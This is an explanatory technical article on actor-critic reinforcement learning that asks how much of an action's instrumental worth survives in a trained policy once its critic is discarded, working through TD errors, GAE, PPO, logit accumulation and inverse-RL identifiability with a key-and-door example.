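# What a trained policy keeps of instrumental worth when its critic is discarded or never trained

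## What do the policy and the critic each learn, and which of them is kept?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score called reward, without being shown the right action. The program tries something and receives a score, sometimes much later, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Researchers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way and, since about 2022, chatbots.

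Many of these algorithms train two functions together. The policy, also called the actor, gives the probability of each action in each situation. The critic estimates future reward. Its estimates help train the policy, and engineers usually discard the critic when training ends. The remaining policy reliably takes actions that earn no reward in themselves, because during training those actions led to reward later. Without the critic, it is not obvious where, if anywhere, the system still records what those actions were worth or what they were for.

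### Reward, return and value

A reinforcement learning problem consists of situations, called states, and the actions available in each. In a board game, the state is the position and an action is a move. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. After each action the environment gives a reward r, a number that is very often zero. A language model typically gets its only substantial reward at the end of an answer, from a program that checks the result or from a second network that predicts human ratings.

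Adding up the rewards from time t onward gives the return:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount γ is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward according to how far off it is. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. Developers of language models normally set γ to 1 because they are optimizing the whole answer and not its individual tokens, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

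The policy is a conditional probability, π(a|s): the chance of taking action a in state s. Given a policy, three further quantities follow.

- The state value is the return to expect from a state onward under the current policy: V(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s].
- The action value is the same expectation after taking a particular action first: Q(s,a) = E[r + γ·V(s′)], where s′ is the state that comes next.
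- The advantage is the difference between them, or how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state: A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Reward and value are easy to confuse, and the rest of the subject depends on the distinction. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that serves as a flying base station for mobile users. Hovering over a dense crowd earns a high immediate reward. If the battery is low, however, flying to a charging station earns less now but more over the whole mission. Charging itself earns no reward. It has value because it lets the drone serve users afterwards, and a learner that considered only immediate reward would never do it.

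The instrumental worth of a state or action is the worth it has because it leads to reward. The environment supplies rewards and values are predictions of them, so if every reward were zero, there would be nothing to predict.

### A key and a door

In a small numerical example, an agent starts in state S, where it can take a key or walk on. Walking on ends the episode with reward 0. Taking the key also earns 0 and moves the agent to state K, where it can open a door for reward 1 or leave for reward 0. Either action in K ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. The untrained policy chooses evenly between the two actions in each state.

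In K, half the attempts receive a reward of 1 and half receive 0, so V(K) = 0.5. Taking the key gives no immediate reward and leads to K one step later, so Q(S,take) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Walking on has a value of 0. V(S) is the average of these two action values, 0.225.

| State | Action | Reward now | Q | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | take the key | 0 | 0.45 | +0.225 |
| S | walk on | 0 | 0 | −0.225 |
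| K | open the door | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| K | leave | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Neither action in S earns an immediate reward. The two actions differ only in what comes after, which only the last two columns show.

The figure of 0.45 depends on the policy as well as the key. If the policy opened the door with probability p, the value of K would be p and the value of taking the key would be 0.9p, which ranges from 0 for a policy that never opens the door to 0.9 for one that always does. The correct values for the critic to learn therefore change as the policy improves.

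### What each of the two learns

The critic learns by regression. After a batch of attempts, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate V(s) for each visited state with the return G that followed, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error, (V(s) − G)². Returns after visits to K are 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so the estimate that minimizes the squared error is their average, 0.5.

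In a language model, the same procedure gives an estimate at every token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with an answer whose final score is 0.73. The critic's estimate starts at 0.45 and rises through 0.62 to 0.73 as the answer is written. Because the next state is just the old text plus the chosen token, Q(s,a) equals r + γ·V(s′) exactly. Anyone with the critic can therefore get a token's advantage by comparing two successive estimates, to the extent that those estimates are accurate.

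The critic and the reward model are both networks that assign a number to a piece of text, but *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them. The reward model scores a finished answer, as an approximation of what the designers want, and stays fixed while the policy trains. The critic scores every partial answer by predicting the reward the current policy will get, and engineers retrain it after each batch to keep up with the policy.

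The policy, by contrast, is a network that learns a probability for each action in each state. The training algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each action tried, in proportion to an estimate of that action's advantage. The form π(a|s) does not require a forecast, so a policy can take the key 98% of the time without containing the number 0.45 anywhere.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measures how far what the policy learns differs from what the critic learns. It begins with a thought experiment about an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The smallest internal representation that still lets a policy act optimally has two states, "accept" and "reject", and holds no information about which part comes next. A critic needs more information,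 because the reward still to come depends on how many parts are left on the line.

They then trained agents on a suite of procedurally generated video games, once with shared layers for the policy and critic and once with separate networks, and estimated what information each network's internal features carried. With separate networks, the policy's features carried 96% less information about which observation follows which, while the critic's carried 324% more. Information about state values rose in both, by 41% in the critic's features and 37% in the policy's. The rise in the policy's features suggests that a policy with its own network can still carry signs of worth, since an outside observer could predict returns better from those features. It doesn't show that the policy uses such predictions.

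### One network with two outputs, or two networks

Engineers build actor-critic systems in two common ways. In the first, the policy and critic share most of a network, called the backbone, but have separate output layers ("heads"), one for action probabilities and one for the value estimate. *CLaaS* (2026), a paper on language models that keep learning while in use, uses this design in training, with a value head on the same backbone as an eight-billion-parameter policy. The value head can be very small. *S3AC* (2026) gives the linear version, v = wᵀh, which multiplies each entry of the network's hidden state h by a learned weight in w and adds up the results. For an eight-billion-parameter model, w holds a few thousand numbers.

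The second way is to give the critic its own weights throughout, which has been the usual choice for language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early and influential example, gave the critic completely separate parameters because, in a shared network, updates to the value estimate can partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. The critic started as a copy of the reward model and was the same size as the policy.

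Current systems still train large critics and keep only the policy at the end. *T1* (2026), on training agents to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, pairs a policy of 122 billion parameters with a critic of the same architecture, except that a head producing a single number replaces the critic's language output. The two models take turns on the same hardware. Before the first real policy update, the engineers train both models together in a warm-up and save only the critic.

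Critics are unpopular largely because they require a second network. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, notes that the critic roughly doubles the memory a run needs, and that when its predictions drift, the policy's updates drift too. Many developers have therefore moved to methods that train no critic, such as group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same prompt.

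### What goes at deployment

A trained policy can act without its critic. A language model, for example, needs only π(a|s) to choose a token, not the value estimate. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that actor-critic methods for language models use the critic only to reduce noise in the policy's updates, which is unnecessary once the updates stop. In *EVOL* (2026), a system that recommends a sequence of study topics to a student, the critic must be discarded after training because it relies on a simulator's running estimate of what the student has mastered. The policy receives only the student's starting level so that it can work without the simulator.

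Discarding the critic removes much more when the policy and critic are separate networks than when they share a backbone. With separate networks, everything the critic learned is lost, including any internal features it built to predict reward. If they share a backbone, only the small value head is removed. The policy keeps the layers beneath it, which the value estimate's training signal helped to shape unless the engineers blocked that signal from reaching the backbone.

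How strongly a value head shapes the backbone it shares with a policy depends on the head's weights. *S3AC* points out that the gradient for a linear head is proportional to the hidden state h, while the gradient passed to the backbone is proportional to the head's weights w, which start out small. Most of the early learning therefore happens in the head. *S3AC* is about training critics, but the same arithmetic holds for a backbone shared with a policy, and it suggests that a value head trained briefly may have changed the backbone rather little by the time it is removed.

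A critic trained as a separate model is often lost permanently. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reported that most researchers and engineers who used proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard actor-critic algorithm for language models, deployed only the policy and either never saved the critic or never released it.

They proposed keeping the critic and using it while generating text. At each token, Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations. The policy suggests candidates, the critic scores the partial texts they lead to, and the search picks the token whose branch it visited most. In one test, the model had to continue the sentence "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." in a positive tone. The policy's most likely next word was "bad", but the search guided by the critic chose "person".

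On that task, search raised the success rate over plain sampling from the same policy by 34 percentage points for positive continuations and 26 for negative ones. Some of the gain must come from looking ahead, which takes extra computation. But when Liu and colleagues had the critic pick the best of 50 finished samples, the success rate changed little, if at all, and longer PPO training did not close the gap either. The discarded critic evidently held information about partial texts that the policy did not use when sampled on its own.

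The critic is usually dropped after training, but there are exceptions. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat elite human players, combined a policy with a value network inside a tree search. *MODIP* (2026), which concerns a class of policies called diffusion policies, uses a planner that looks a limited number of steps ahead, with learned value heads to estimate the value of what comes after the last step. Other methods, including Q-learning, learn action values and pick the action with the highest one. They have no separate policy to keep, because the value estimates themselves determine the action.

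A trained critic can also be kept. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) freezes one and reuses it as the reward signal for further training. Early in its own training, that critic already ranked attempts usefully, but its values could not yet be read as probabilities of success.

### How much, and what for

If training succeeds and the policy takes the key nearly every time, it has acquired a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. A trace of purpose would be information in the trained system from which someone could learn two separate facts, how much that disposition was worth and which reward it served.

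Suppose the designers in the example give a reward of 1 for opening the door because there is a gem behind it, and in a second training run they give the same reward because the door is the way out of a burning building. The states, actions and rewards are identical, so the critic learns the same values in both runs. For a policy that chooses evenly among its actions, these are 0.5 in K and 0.225 in S. The values would also be the same if the reward were made up of 0.6 for the gem and 0.4 for the escape. An ordinary critic outputs one number per state, the total expected future reward, and the separate contributions can't be recovered from that total.

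Keeping the critic would therefore help directly with only one of the two questions, how much a means was worth. The policy alone outputs only the probability of taking the key, not the key's worth or the reward behind it. Someone might conceivably work back from that probability to the key's worth of 0.45 and still not know whether the key was for the gem or the way out.

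## How does the critic's estimate of worth get into the policy?

In the key-and-door example, the critic learns that holding the key is worth 0.5, and the policy learns to take the key. The critic influences the policy only through a single number for each action the agent tries. This number estimates the action's advantage and scales the policy's update.

In actor-critic training, how much the policy learns from advantages the critic supplies depends on a setting of the algorithm. The common summary that the policy learns only from those advantages is close to true at one extreme of that setting and false at the other, and most training runs fall somewhere in between.

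### The temporal-difference error

The simplest estimate of an advantage needs one step of experience and two outputs from the critic:

δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The temporal-difference error δ is the reward plus the critic's discounted prediction from the next state, minus V(s_t), its prediction before the action. A positive δ means the action turned out better than the critic had predicted.

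Suppose the critic is accurate for the untrained policy, so V(S) = 0.225 and V(K) = 0.5. When the agent takes the key, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.225 = 0.225, which is the true advantage. The environment has given no reward yet, so all the credit for the key comes from the critic's estimate of the next state. Using this estimate in place of the rewards that actually follow is called bootstrapping.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) show in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that if the critic is exactly right, the temporal-difference error equals the advantage on average. If the critic is wrong, its mistakes go into the policy's update, and collecting more data doesn't remove them.

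### Generalized advantage estimation

An algorithm can also wait and see what happens after the action. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the temporal-difference errors from the action onward, giving later ones less weight:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

The engineer sets λ anywhere from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 only the first error remains. At λ = 1 the intermediate value estimates cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. That leaves Â_t = G_t − V(s_t), the return that followed minus the critic's prediction for s_t.

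The table shows the credit for taking the key under an accurate critic and under an untrained one that outputs 0 everywhere. The last column shows that credit minus the credit for walking on, since the policy's preference depends on the difference between the two.

| Critic | λ | Credit if the agent then opens the door | Credit if it leaves | Average | Average minus credit for walking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
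| Accurate | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.65 | −0.20 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Accurate | 1 | 0.675 | −0.225 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Untrained | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With an accurate critic, λ changes only the noise, but with an untrained critic it determines whether the key gets any credit. At λ = 0, nothing pushes the policy toward the key until the critic has learned that K is worth something. At λ = 1, the reward for opening the door reaches the key directly, so the gap is correct even with an untrained critic.

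Schulman, Moritz and colleagues describe an accurate critic's contribution as a kind of reward shaping, in which the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), replaces each reward r. This leaves every action's advantage unchanged but moves the reward earlier. Taking the key now gives a reward of 0.225 immediately, and the later steps give zero on average. A λ below 1 then discounts later terms that would mostly add noise.

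The algorithm updates the policy using the old critic, then retrains the critic on the same batch. If it retrained the critic first and the critic fitted the batch perfectly, every temporal-difference error would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that batch.

### At λ = 1 the critic cancels on average

The policy gradient is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters, θ, raises the expected return fastest. An algorithm estimates it by averaging Â·∇log π(a|s) over the actions the agent took, where ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely. At λ = 1, the critic only supplies the baseline, V(s), which the algorithm subtracts from the return to get Â.

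Any baseline b that depends on the state and not on the action contributes zero on average:

Σ_a π(a|s)·b·∇log π(a|s) = b·Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = b·∇(Σ_a π(a|s)) = b·∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π·∇log π = ∇π. The action probabilities then sum to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

In the example, the baseline cancels out of the average update to the policy. Let the policy's single parameter in S be the log-odds of taking the key, ln(p/(1−p)). At even chances, an attempt that takes the key pushes the log-odds by half its credit, and an attempt that walks on pushes them by minus half its credit. The average push is 0.1125 with a baseline of either 0.225 or 0. With an absurd baseline of 10, the push is −4.55 when the agent takes the key and opens the door, −5 when it takes the key and leaves, and +5 when it walks on. Weighted by how often each happens, these still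 average 0.1125.

So at λ = 1 the critic's estimate of the key's worth adds nothing to the average update. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, used this to train a language model of about four billion parameters. They gave the critic information that the policy didn't have, such as the completed grid of a Sudoku puzzle that the policy was solving one cell at a time. In all four of their experiments, the policy trained with this better-informed critic did best, with the largest gain over an ordinary critic in Sudoku. Because they kept λ at 1, the extra information could help only by making the updates less noisy.

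The choice of baseline can change where training ends up even when it doesn't change the amount of noise. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) ran 15 training runs on a toy problem with three actions, whose rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared baselines half a point above and half a point below the one that minimizes noise, which produce equal noise. With the higher baseline, every run ended on the best action, while with the lower one some runs settled on the action with reward 0.7. A low baseline makes almost any reward count as better than expected, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happened to try.

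Mei, Szepesvári and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, proved a related result for the natural policy gradient, which corrects the update for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. Without a baseline, training can lock onto an inferior action forever. With the true state value as the baseline and a suitable step size, it reaches the best policy with probability 1. The variance of the gradient estimates is unbounded in both cases, so they attribute the difference to less aggressive updates. A critic at λ = 1 can therefore affect which habits a particular run acquires, even though it doesn't change the average direction of learning.

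### How far real training depends on the critic

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues found that values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best for their simulated walking robots, and that λ = 0 let in too much of the critic's error and performed poorly.

The effect of setting λ to 0.95 depends on the length of the task, because the weight on the final reward shrinks by a factor of λ for each step between an action and that reward. In a language model that gets its only reward at the end of an answer, the weight is about 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end and effectively zero for one 1,000 places before it. The credit for early tokens then comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's estimate over the next few dozen tokens, so it is nearly right to say that the policy learns from the critic's advantages.

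The choice of λ varies. According to *VAPO* (2025), which concerns training models on long chains of reasoning, an earlier method called VC-PPO used λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages and 1.0 for the critic's training targets. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports that 1.0 worked better than 0.95, as the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had also found. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against lower values for language models in general, because of the bias they introduce.

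Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured the harm from this dependence across more than 1,200 training runs. They set λ according to the length of the task, a rule they took from *VAPO*, so that the observed return always kept at least a chosen share of the weight. They tried shares of about 0.005%, 14% and 51%. On mathematics problems, once each update drew on 1,024 attempts, a method with no critic overtook the version with the smallest share but only drew level with the other two. More attempts average out noise, but they don't remove the consistent error from a wrong critic.

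The critic was still useful in harder tasks. On a simulated running robot with 200-step episodes, the two versions that relied less on the critic were still ahead at the largest batch Wei and colleagues tried, 65,536 attempts per update.

Bootstrapping also requires a critic whose estimates distinguish one step from the next. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) points out that when γ and λ are both 1, standard training gives the critic the same target, the final score, at every token of an answer. The true expected score can rise and fall as the answer develops, but no single answer shows this. *Hista and Numca* found that a critic's estimates on unseen problems collapsed to the average score of several attempts at the same problem. Such a critic gives successive tokens nearly equal values, so every temporal-difference error before the last is close to zero, and the policy would get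 little information from the critic about any particular step, at any λ.

That can't be true of every critic, because the one that Liu, Cohen and colleagues kept after training ranked partial texts well enough to improve the choice of words. So whether a policy receives step-by-step estimates of worth depends on both λ and how well its critic was trained.

### The PPO update

Once the algorithm has its advantage estimates, PPO uses them to change the policy by a limited amount. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the agent took it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximize the average of

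min(ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Â)

where "clip" forces ρ into the given range and ε is typically 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage, the incentive to make it more likely disappears once its probability has grown by 20%. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to make it less likely disappears once its probability has fallen by 20%. Starting from even chances, one round of PPO has no reason to push the probability of taking the key past 0.60.

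The limit makes training far more stable. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the method scored 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it. But the limit also discards information about how large an advantage is. With enough passes over the same batch, an advantage of 0.2 and an advantage of 2 can both move the probability to about 0.60. Many implementations, including the one Wei and colleagues used, also rescale the advantages within each batch, so multiplying every reward by ten would leave the policy's updates almost unchanged.

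Other parts of training also influence the policy besides advantages. If the policy and critic share a network, PPO's full objective subtracts the critic's squared error, so the critic's learning changes layers that the policy also uses. Many versions add an entropy bonus, which favors spreading probability over several actions regardless of their worth. Language models also begin this training already favoring some outputs over others because of their earlier training on text.

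### A running total of past advantages

To see what accumulates in the policy, it helps to use the simplest kind, a table with one adjustable number θ(s,a) for each action in each state. These numbers are logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(θ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(s,b))

With two actions, the difference between their logits is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that the natural policy gradient takes a very simple form for this policy when the advantages are exact:

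θ_new(s,a) = θ_old(s,a) + (η/(1−γ))·A(s,a)

Here η is the learning rate. Each update adds a fixed multiple of an action's current advantage to that action's logit. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024) describes PPO as closely related to this method, which makes the method a useful idealization of PPO.

With the multiple η/(1−γ) set to 1, each update raises the log-odds of taking the key by A(S,take) − A(S,walk on). V(S) appears in both advantages and cancels, leaving Q(S,take) − Q(S,walk on) = 0.9·V(K). In K, each update raises the log-odds of opening the door by 1, so V(K), which equals the probability of opening the door, also rises.

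| Updates done | V(K) | A(S,take) | Log-odds of taking the key | Probability of taking the key | Next addition to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.256 | 0.450 | 0.61 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.197 | 1.108 | 0.75 | 0.793 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.111 | 1.901 | 0.87 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.053 | 2.758 | 0.94 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.023 | 3.642 | 0.97 | 0.894 |

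The advantage of taking the key rises at first, because the key becomes more useful as the agent gets better at opening the door. It then shrinks toward zero, because once the policy nearly always takes the key, taking it is barely better than the policy's average behavior. Meanwhile, the value of taking the key rises from 0.45 to almost 0.9. An action the policy has learned can therefore have an advantage near zero and still be useful.

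The log-odds, by contrast, hold a running total. After four updates they equal 2.758, which is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.731 + 0.881 + 0.953), the sum of the key's worth under four successive versions of the policy. *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* (2019) describes an algorithm that explicitly builds its policy this way, as a softmax over the sum of all previous action-value estimates.

Because the log-odds are a running total, they also keep the critic's old mistakes. If the critic had begun with V(K) = 0.8 instead of 0.5 at λ = 0, the first update would have added 0.72 instead of 0.45. Correcting the critic afterwards would fix later additions, but the extra 0.27 would stay in the policy even after the engineers discarded the critic.

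### Preferences within a state

Adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only differences between actions matter. Advantages are relative too, since they average to zero under the policy's own probabilities, as Liu, Li and Wei note. In the second update, taking the key gains 0.256 and walking on loses 0.402, and these cancel when weighted by the actions' probabilities, 0.61 and 0.39.

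Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives a stricter version for the ordinary policy gradient. After the agent tries an action that had probability P, that action's logit changes by η(1−P)A, and the other logits together change by the same amount in the opposite direction. Because of the factor 1−P, a success with an action that had a 90% probability moves its logit only a ninth as far as the same success would at 10%.

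An update can thus shift preference among the actions available in a state, but it can't record that the state itself is good. The worth of having the key appears one step earlier, in S, as a preference for the action that leads to K. In K, the logits encode only a preference for opening the door over leaving. The policy doesn't store V(S), which limits what anyone can later recover from the policy.

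### Where the table is only a guide

This simple sum depends on the natural policy gradient. Agarwal and colleagues show that under the ordinary gradient, the change in each logit is also proportional to how often the agent visits the state and how often it takes the action there. With a step size of 1, the first update in the example would raise the log-odds by 0.225 in both states, compared with 0.45 in S and 1 in K under the natural gradient. The total in the policy then reflects both an action's worth and how often the agent tried it.

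Neural networks differ further from the tabular case because they don't store a separate number for each state and action. The same parameters determine the probabilities in every state, so an update that makes the agent more likely to take a key in one room can also make it more likely to take one in a room it has never entered, for which the critic never produced an estimate. Li's formulas describe the intended change in logits, but the actual change depends on the network's architecture.

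Some of the critic's information may never enter the policy network. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues note that a policy with limited capacity responds only to the part of the advantage function that its parameters can express. According to Wei and colleagues, common optimizers such as AdamW also make the size of an update largely independent of the size of the gradient. The logits of a large network therefore reflect the direction of past advantages more faithfully than their size.

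## What can be read back from the policy once the critic is gone?

Suppose someone wants to work out from the finished policy what taking the key was worth, after the critic has been deleted. The policy gives them the probability of every action in every state. Assume they also know the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state after each action. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward from this information.

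How much the observer can infer depends on how the policy chooses actions. If it always takes the best action, the observer learns only which action that is. A reward of zero everywhere would explain the same behavior, because every action would then be equally good. A policy that makes better actions more likely, without ever ruling out the others, is much more informative. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning produces such policies, so it is a favorable case for inferring worth from the policy.

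### Reading advantages from probabilities

In entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus in each state is τ times the entropy of the policy there, −Σ_a π(a|s)·log π(a|s). Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if it spreads its choices evenly. The temperature, τ, sets how much randomness counts relative to reward. Values now include future bonuses as well as future rewards, and the best policy has an exact formula:

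V(s) = τ·log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ)

Taking logarithms of the second line gives τ·log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the advantage. Anyone who knows the temperature τ can therefore calculate every action's advantage from its probability.

In the key-and-door example, suppose the temperature is 0.5, the discount is 0.9, and the reward is 1 for opening the door and 0 for everything else. Then V(K) = 0.5 × ln(e² + 1) = 1.063, which is more than the reward of 1 because it includes the entropy bonus. Taking the key is worth 0.9 × 1.063 = 0.957, and V(S) is 1.03. The best policy takes the key with probability 0.87 and opens the door with probability 0.88.

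An observer who sees only the 0.87 can compute the log-odds of taking the key, 1.914. If they also know the temperature, they can multiply by it to get 0.957, which is exactly how much better it is to take the key than to walk on. Without the temperature they would get only the ratio of worth to temperature, since a door worth 10 at a temperature of 5 would produce the same policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that choices alone can't reveal the temperature.

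The 0.957 is the sum of the reward for taking the key and the discounted value of holding it. The observer needs to know how much each part contributes to say that the key is a means to an end.

### Any value function fits the policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the policy doesn't determine this division at all. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, any discount below 1, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. There is then exactly one reward function for which the policy is optimal and v is its value function:

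r(s,a) = τ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

The proof starts by treating v as the value function. The action value Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[v(s′)] is then τ·log π(a|s) + v(s). Putting this into the formula for V gives

τ·log Σ_a π(a|s)·exp(v(s)/τ) = v(s) + τ·log Σ_a π(a|s) = v(s)

because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation that the value function must satisfy. To show that no other function does, Cao and colleagues look at the state where a rival solution exceeds v by the most. The equation implies that this largest excess is at most γ times itself, so it can't be positive. The same argument rules out a shortfall. With V = v, the formula for the best policy gives back π.

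Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the state values, one per state. The example has four rewards and two independent probabilities, and the missing numbers are V(S) and V(K). The value at the end of the episode is 0 by definition.

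The theorem needs a discount below 1, which language model developers don't normally use. But Cao and colleagues derive the same result for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where v can be chosen freely at every step except the end.

### Two rewards, one policy

The table shows three reward functions for the same policy. In the first, only the door gives a reward. The formula gives the second when V(K) is set to 0 and V(S) is unchanged, and the third when both are set to 0.

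| | Only the door pays | The key itself pays | Every state is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking the key | 0 | 0.957 | −0.069 |
| Reward for walking on | 0 | 0 | −1.026 |
| Reward for opening the door | 1 | −0.063 | −0.063 |
| Reward for leaving | 0 | −1.063 | −1.063 |
| V(S) | 1.026 | 1.026 | 0 |
| V(K) | 1.063 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of taking the key | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Probability of opening the door | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

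In the first column, the key is purely a means, because taking it gives no reward and all its worth comes from the door. In the second, taking the key gives an immediate reward of 0.957 and holding it is worth nothing. The agent still usually opens the door, but only because leaving gives a lower return. No amount of observing the policy in this environment could distinguish the two cases.

The step from the first column to the second is an example of potential-based reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step leaves the optimal policy unchanged, where Φ can be any function of the state and is called a potential. Over an episode the added terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which no action can change. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward,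 no other kind of change preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

Here the potential is 0 everywhere except in K, where it is 1.063, the value an exact critic would assign to K. Taking the key gains 0.9 × 1.063 = 0.957, and both actions in K lose 1.063.

Using V as the potential in both states gives the third column, where each reward is the temporal-difference error under an exact critic.

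*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, with dynamics and discount held fixed, the difference in value between any two policies is the same for every reward that fits the observed policy. In all three columns, always taking the key and opening the door is worth 0.9 more than always walking on. An observer can therefore rank policies in the current environment without knowing the reward.

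The choice of reward matters once the environment changes. If the key no longer led to the door and the agent trained again from the start, it would take the key half the time with the first reward, since neither action in S would be worth anything. It would still take the key 87% of the time with the second.

Guessing that the first reward is the right one because it is simpler may well be sensible for a door and a key, but that guess comes from the observer's background knowledge, not from the policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also cite a warning from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) about the harder problem of inferring both the reward and how the agent turns rewards into choices. In that problem, a preference for simple explanations always admits degenerate solutions.

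### What the critic would have added

Putting the critic's two values into the formula gives a reward of 0.5 × ln(0.871) + 1.026 − 0.9 × 1.063 = 0 for taking the key and 0.5 × ln(0.881) + 1.063 = 1 for opening the door. The policy, exact values and known dynamics together determine the reward, so discarding an exact critic removes the numbers needed to recover the reward from the policy.

Real critics are less useful than this because their errors carry over into the inferred reward. If the critic's V(K) is too high by 0.1, the inferred reward is 0.1 too high for the door and 0.09 too low for the key. *Hista and Numca* found that, on unseen problems, the critic's estimates had collapsed to a single number per problem. With no discount, the formula then misleadingly gives every step before the last a reward of τ·log π(a|s), as if each step were rewarded for its own sake.

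Most critics also predict reward without the entropy bonus. In the example, such a critic would learn 0.88 for K instead of 1.06, and the formula would then give the door an apparent reward of 0.82. The observer can correct this error by computing the missing bonus from the policy and the dynamics.

Real policies aren't exactly optimal either. After five updates in the earlier table of accumulated logits, the log-odds were 5 for opening the door and 3.642 for taking the key. If opening the door gives a reward of 1, a temperature of 0.2 would explain the behavior in K perfectly. An optimal policy at that temperature would have log-odds of 4.51 for taking the key, so an observer who assumed the policy was optimal would infer a reward of −0.17 for taking it. The true reward is 0, and the log-odds are lower because the policy hasn't finished learning.

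The probabilities would not reveal this mistake, because any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for some reward, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out. Skalse and Abate regard a wrong model of the agent's choices as a separate problem from ambiguity, and one that nobody can eliminate entirely. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward.

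The theorem is also only about behavior, showing that the action probabilities don't determine V(K). A neural network computes those probabilities through many layers of internal activations, and the theorem doesn't rule out an estimate of V(K) among them.

### Other ways to get the missing numbers

Cao and colleagues show that if two agents have the same reward but different discounts or dynamics, their policies together usually determine the reward up to a constant. This holds exactly when the difference in discount or dynamics affects the values of different actions differently enough that the resulting linear equations have only one solution, apart from constants.

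In the example, an agent with the door-only reward would take the key with probability 0.74 at a discount of 0.5, compared with 0.87 at a discount of 0.9. If the reward were for the key itself, the probability would be 0.87 at both discounts, since the reward comes immediately. An observer with both door-only policies can calculate V(K). The log-odds of taking the key fall from 1.914 at the higher discount to 1.063 at the lower, a difference of 0.851. Multiplying this by the temperature gives 0.425, and dividing by the difference in discounts, 0.4, gives a V(K) of 1.06.

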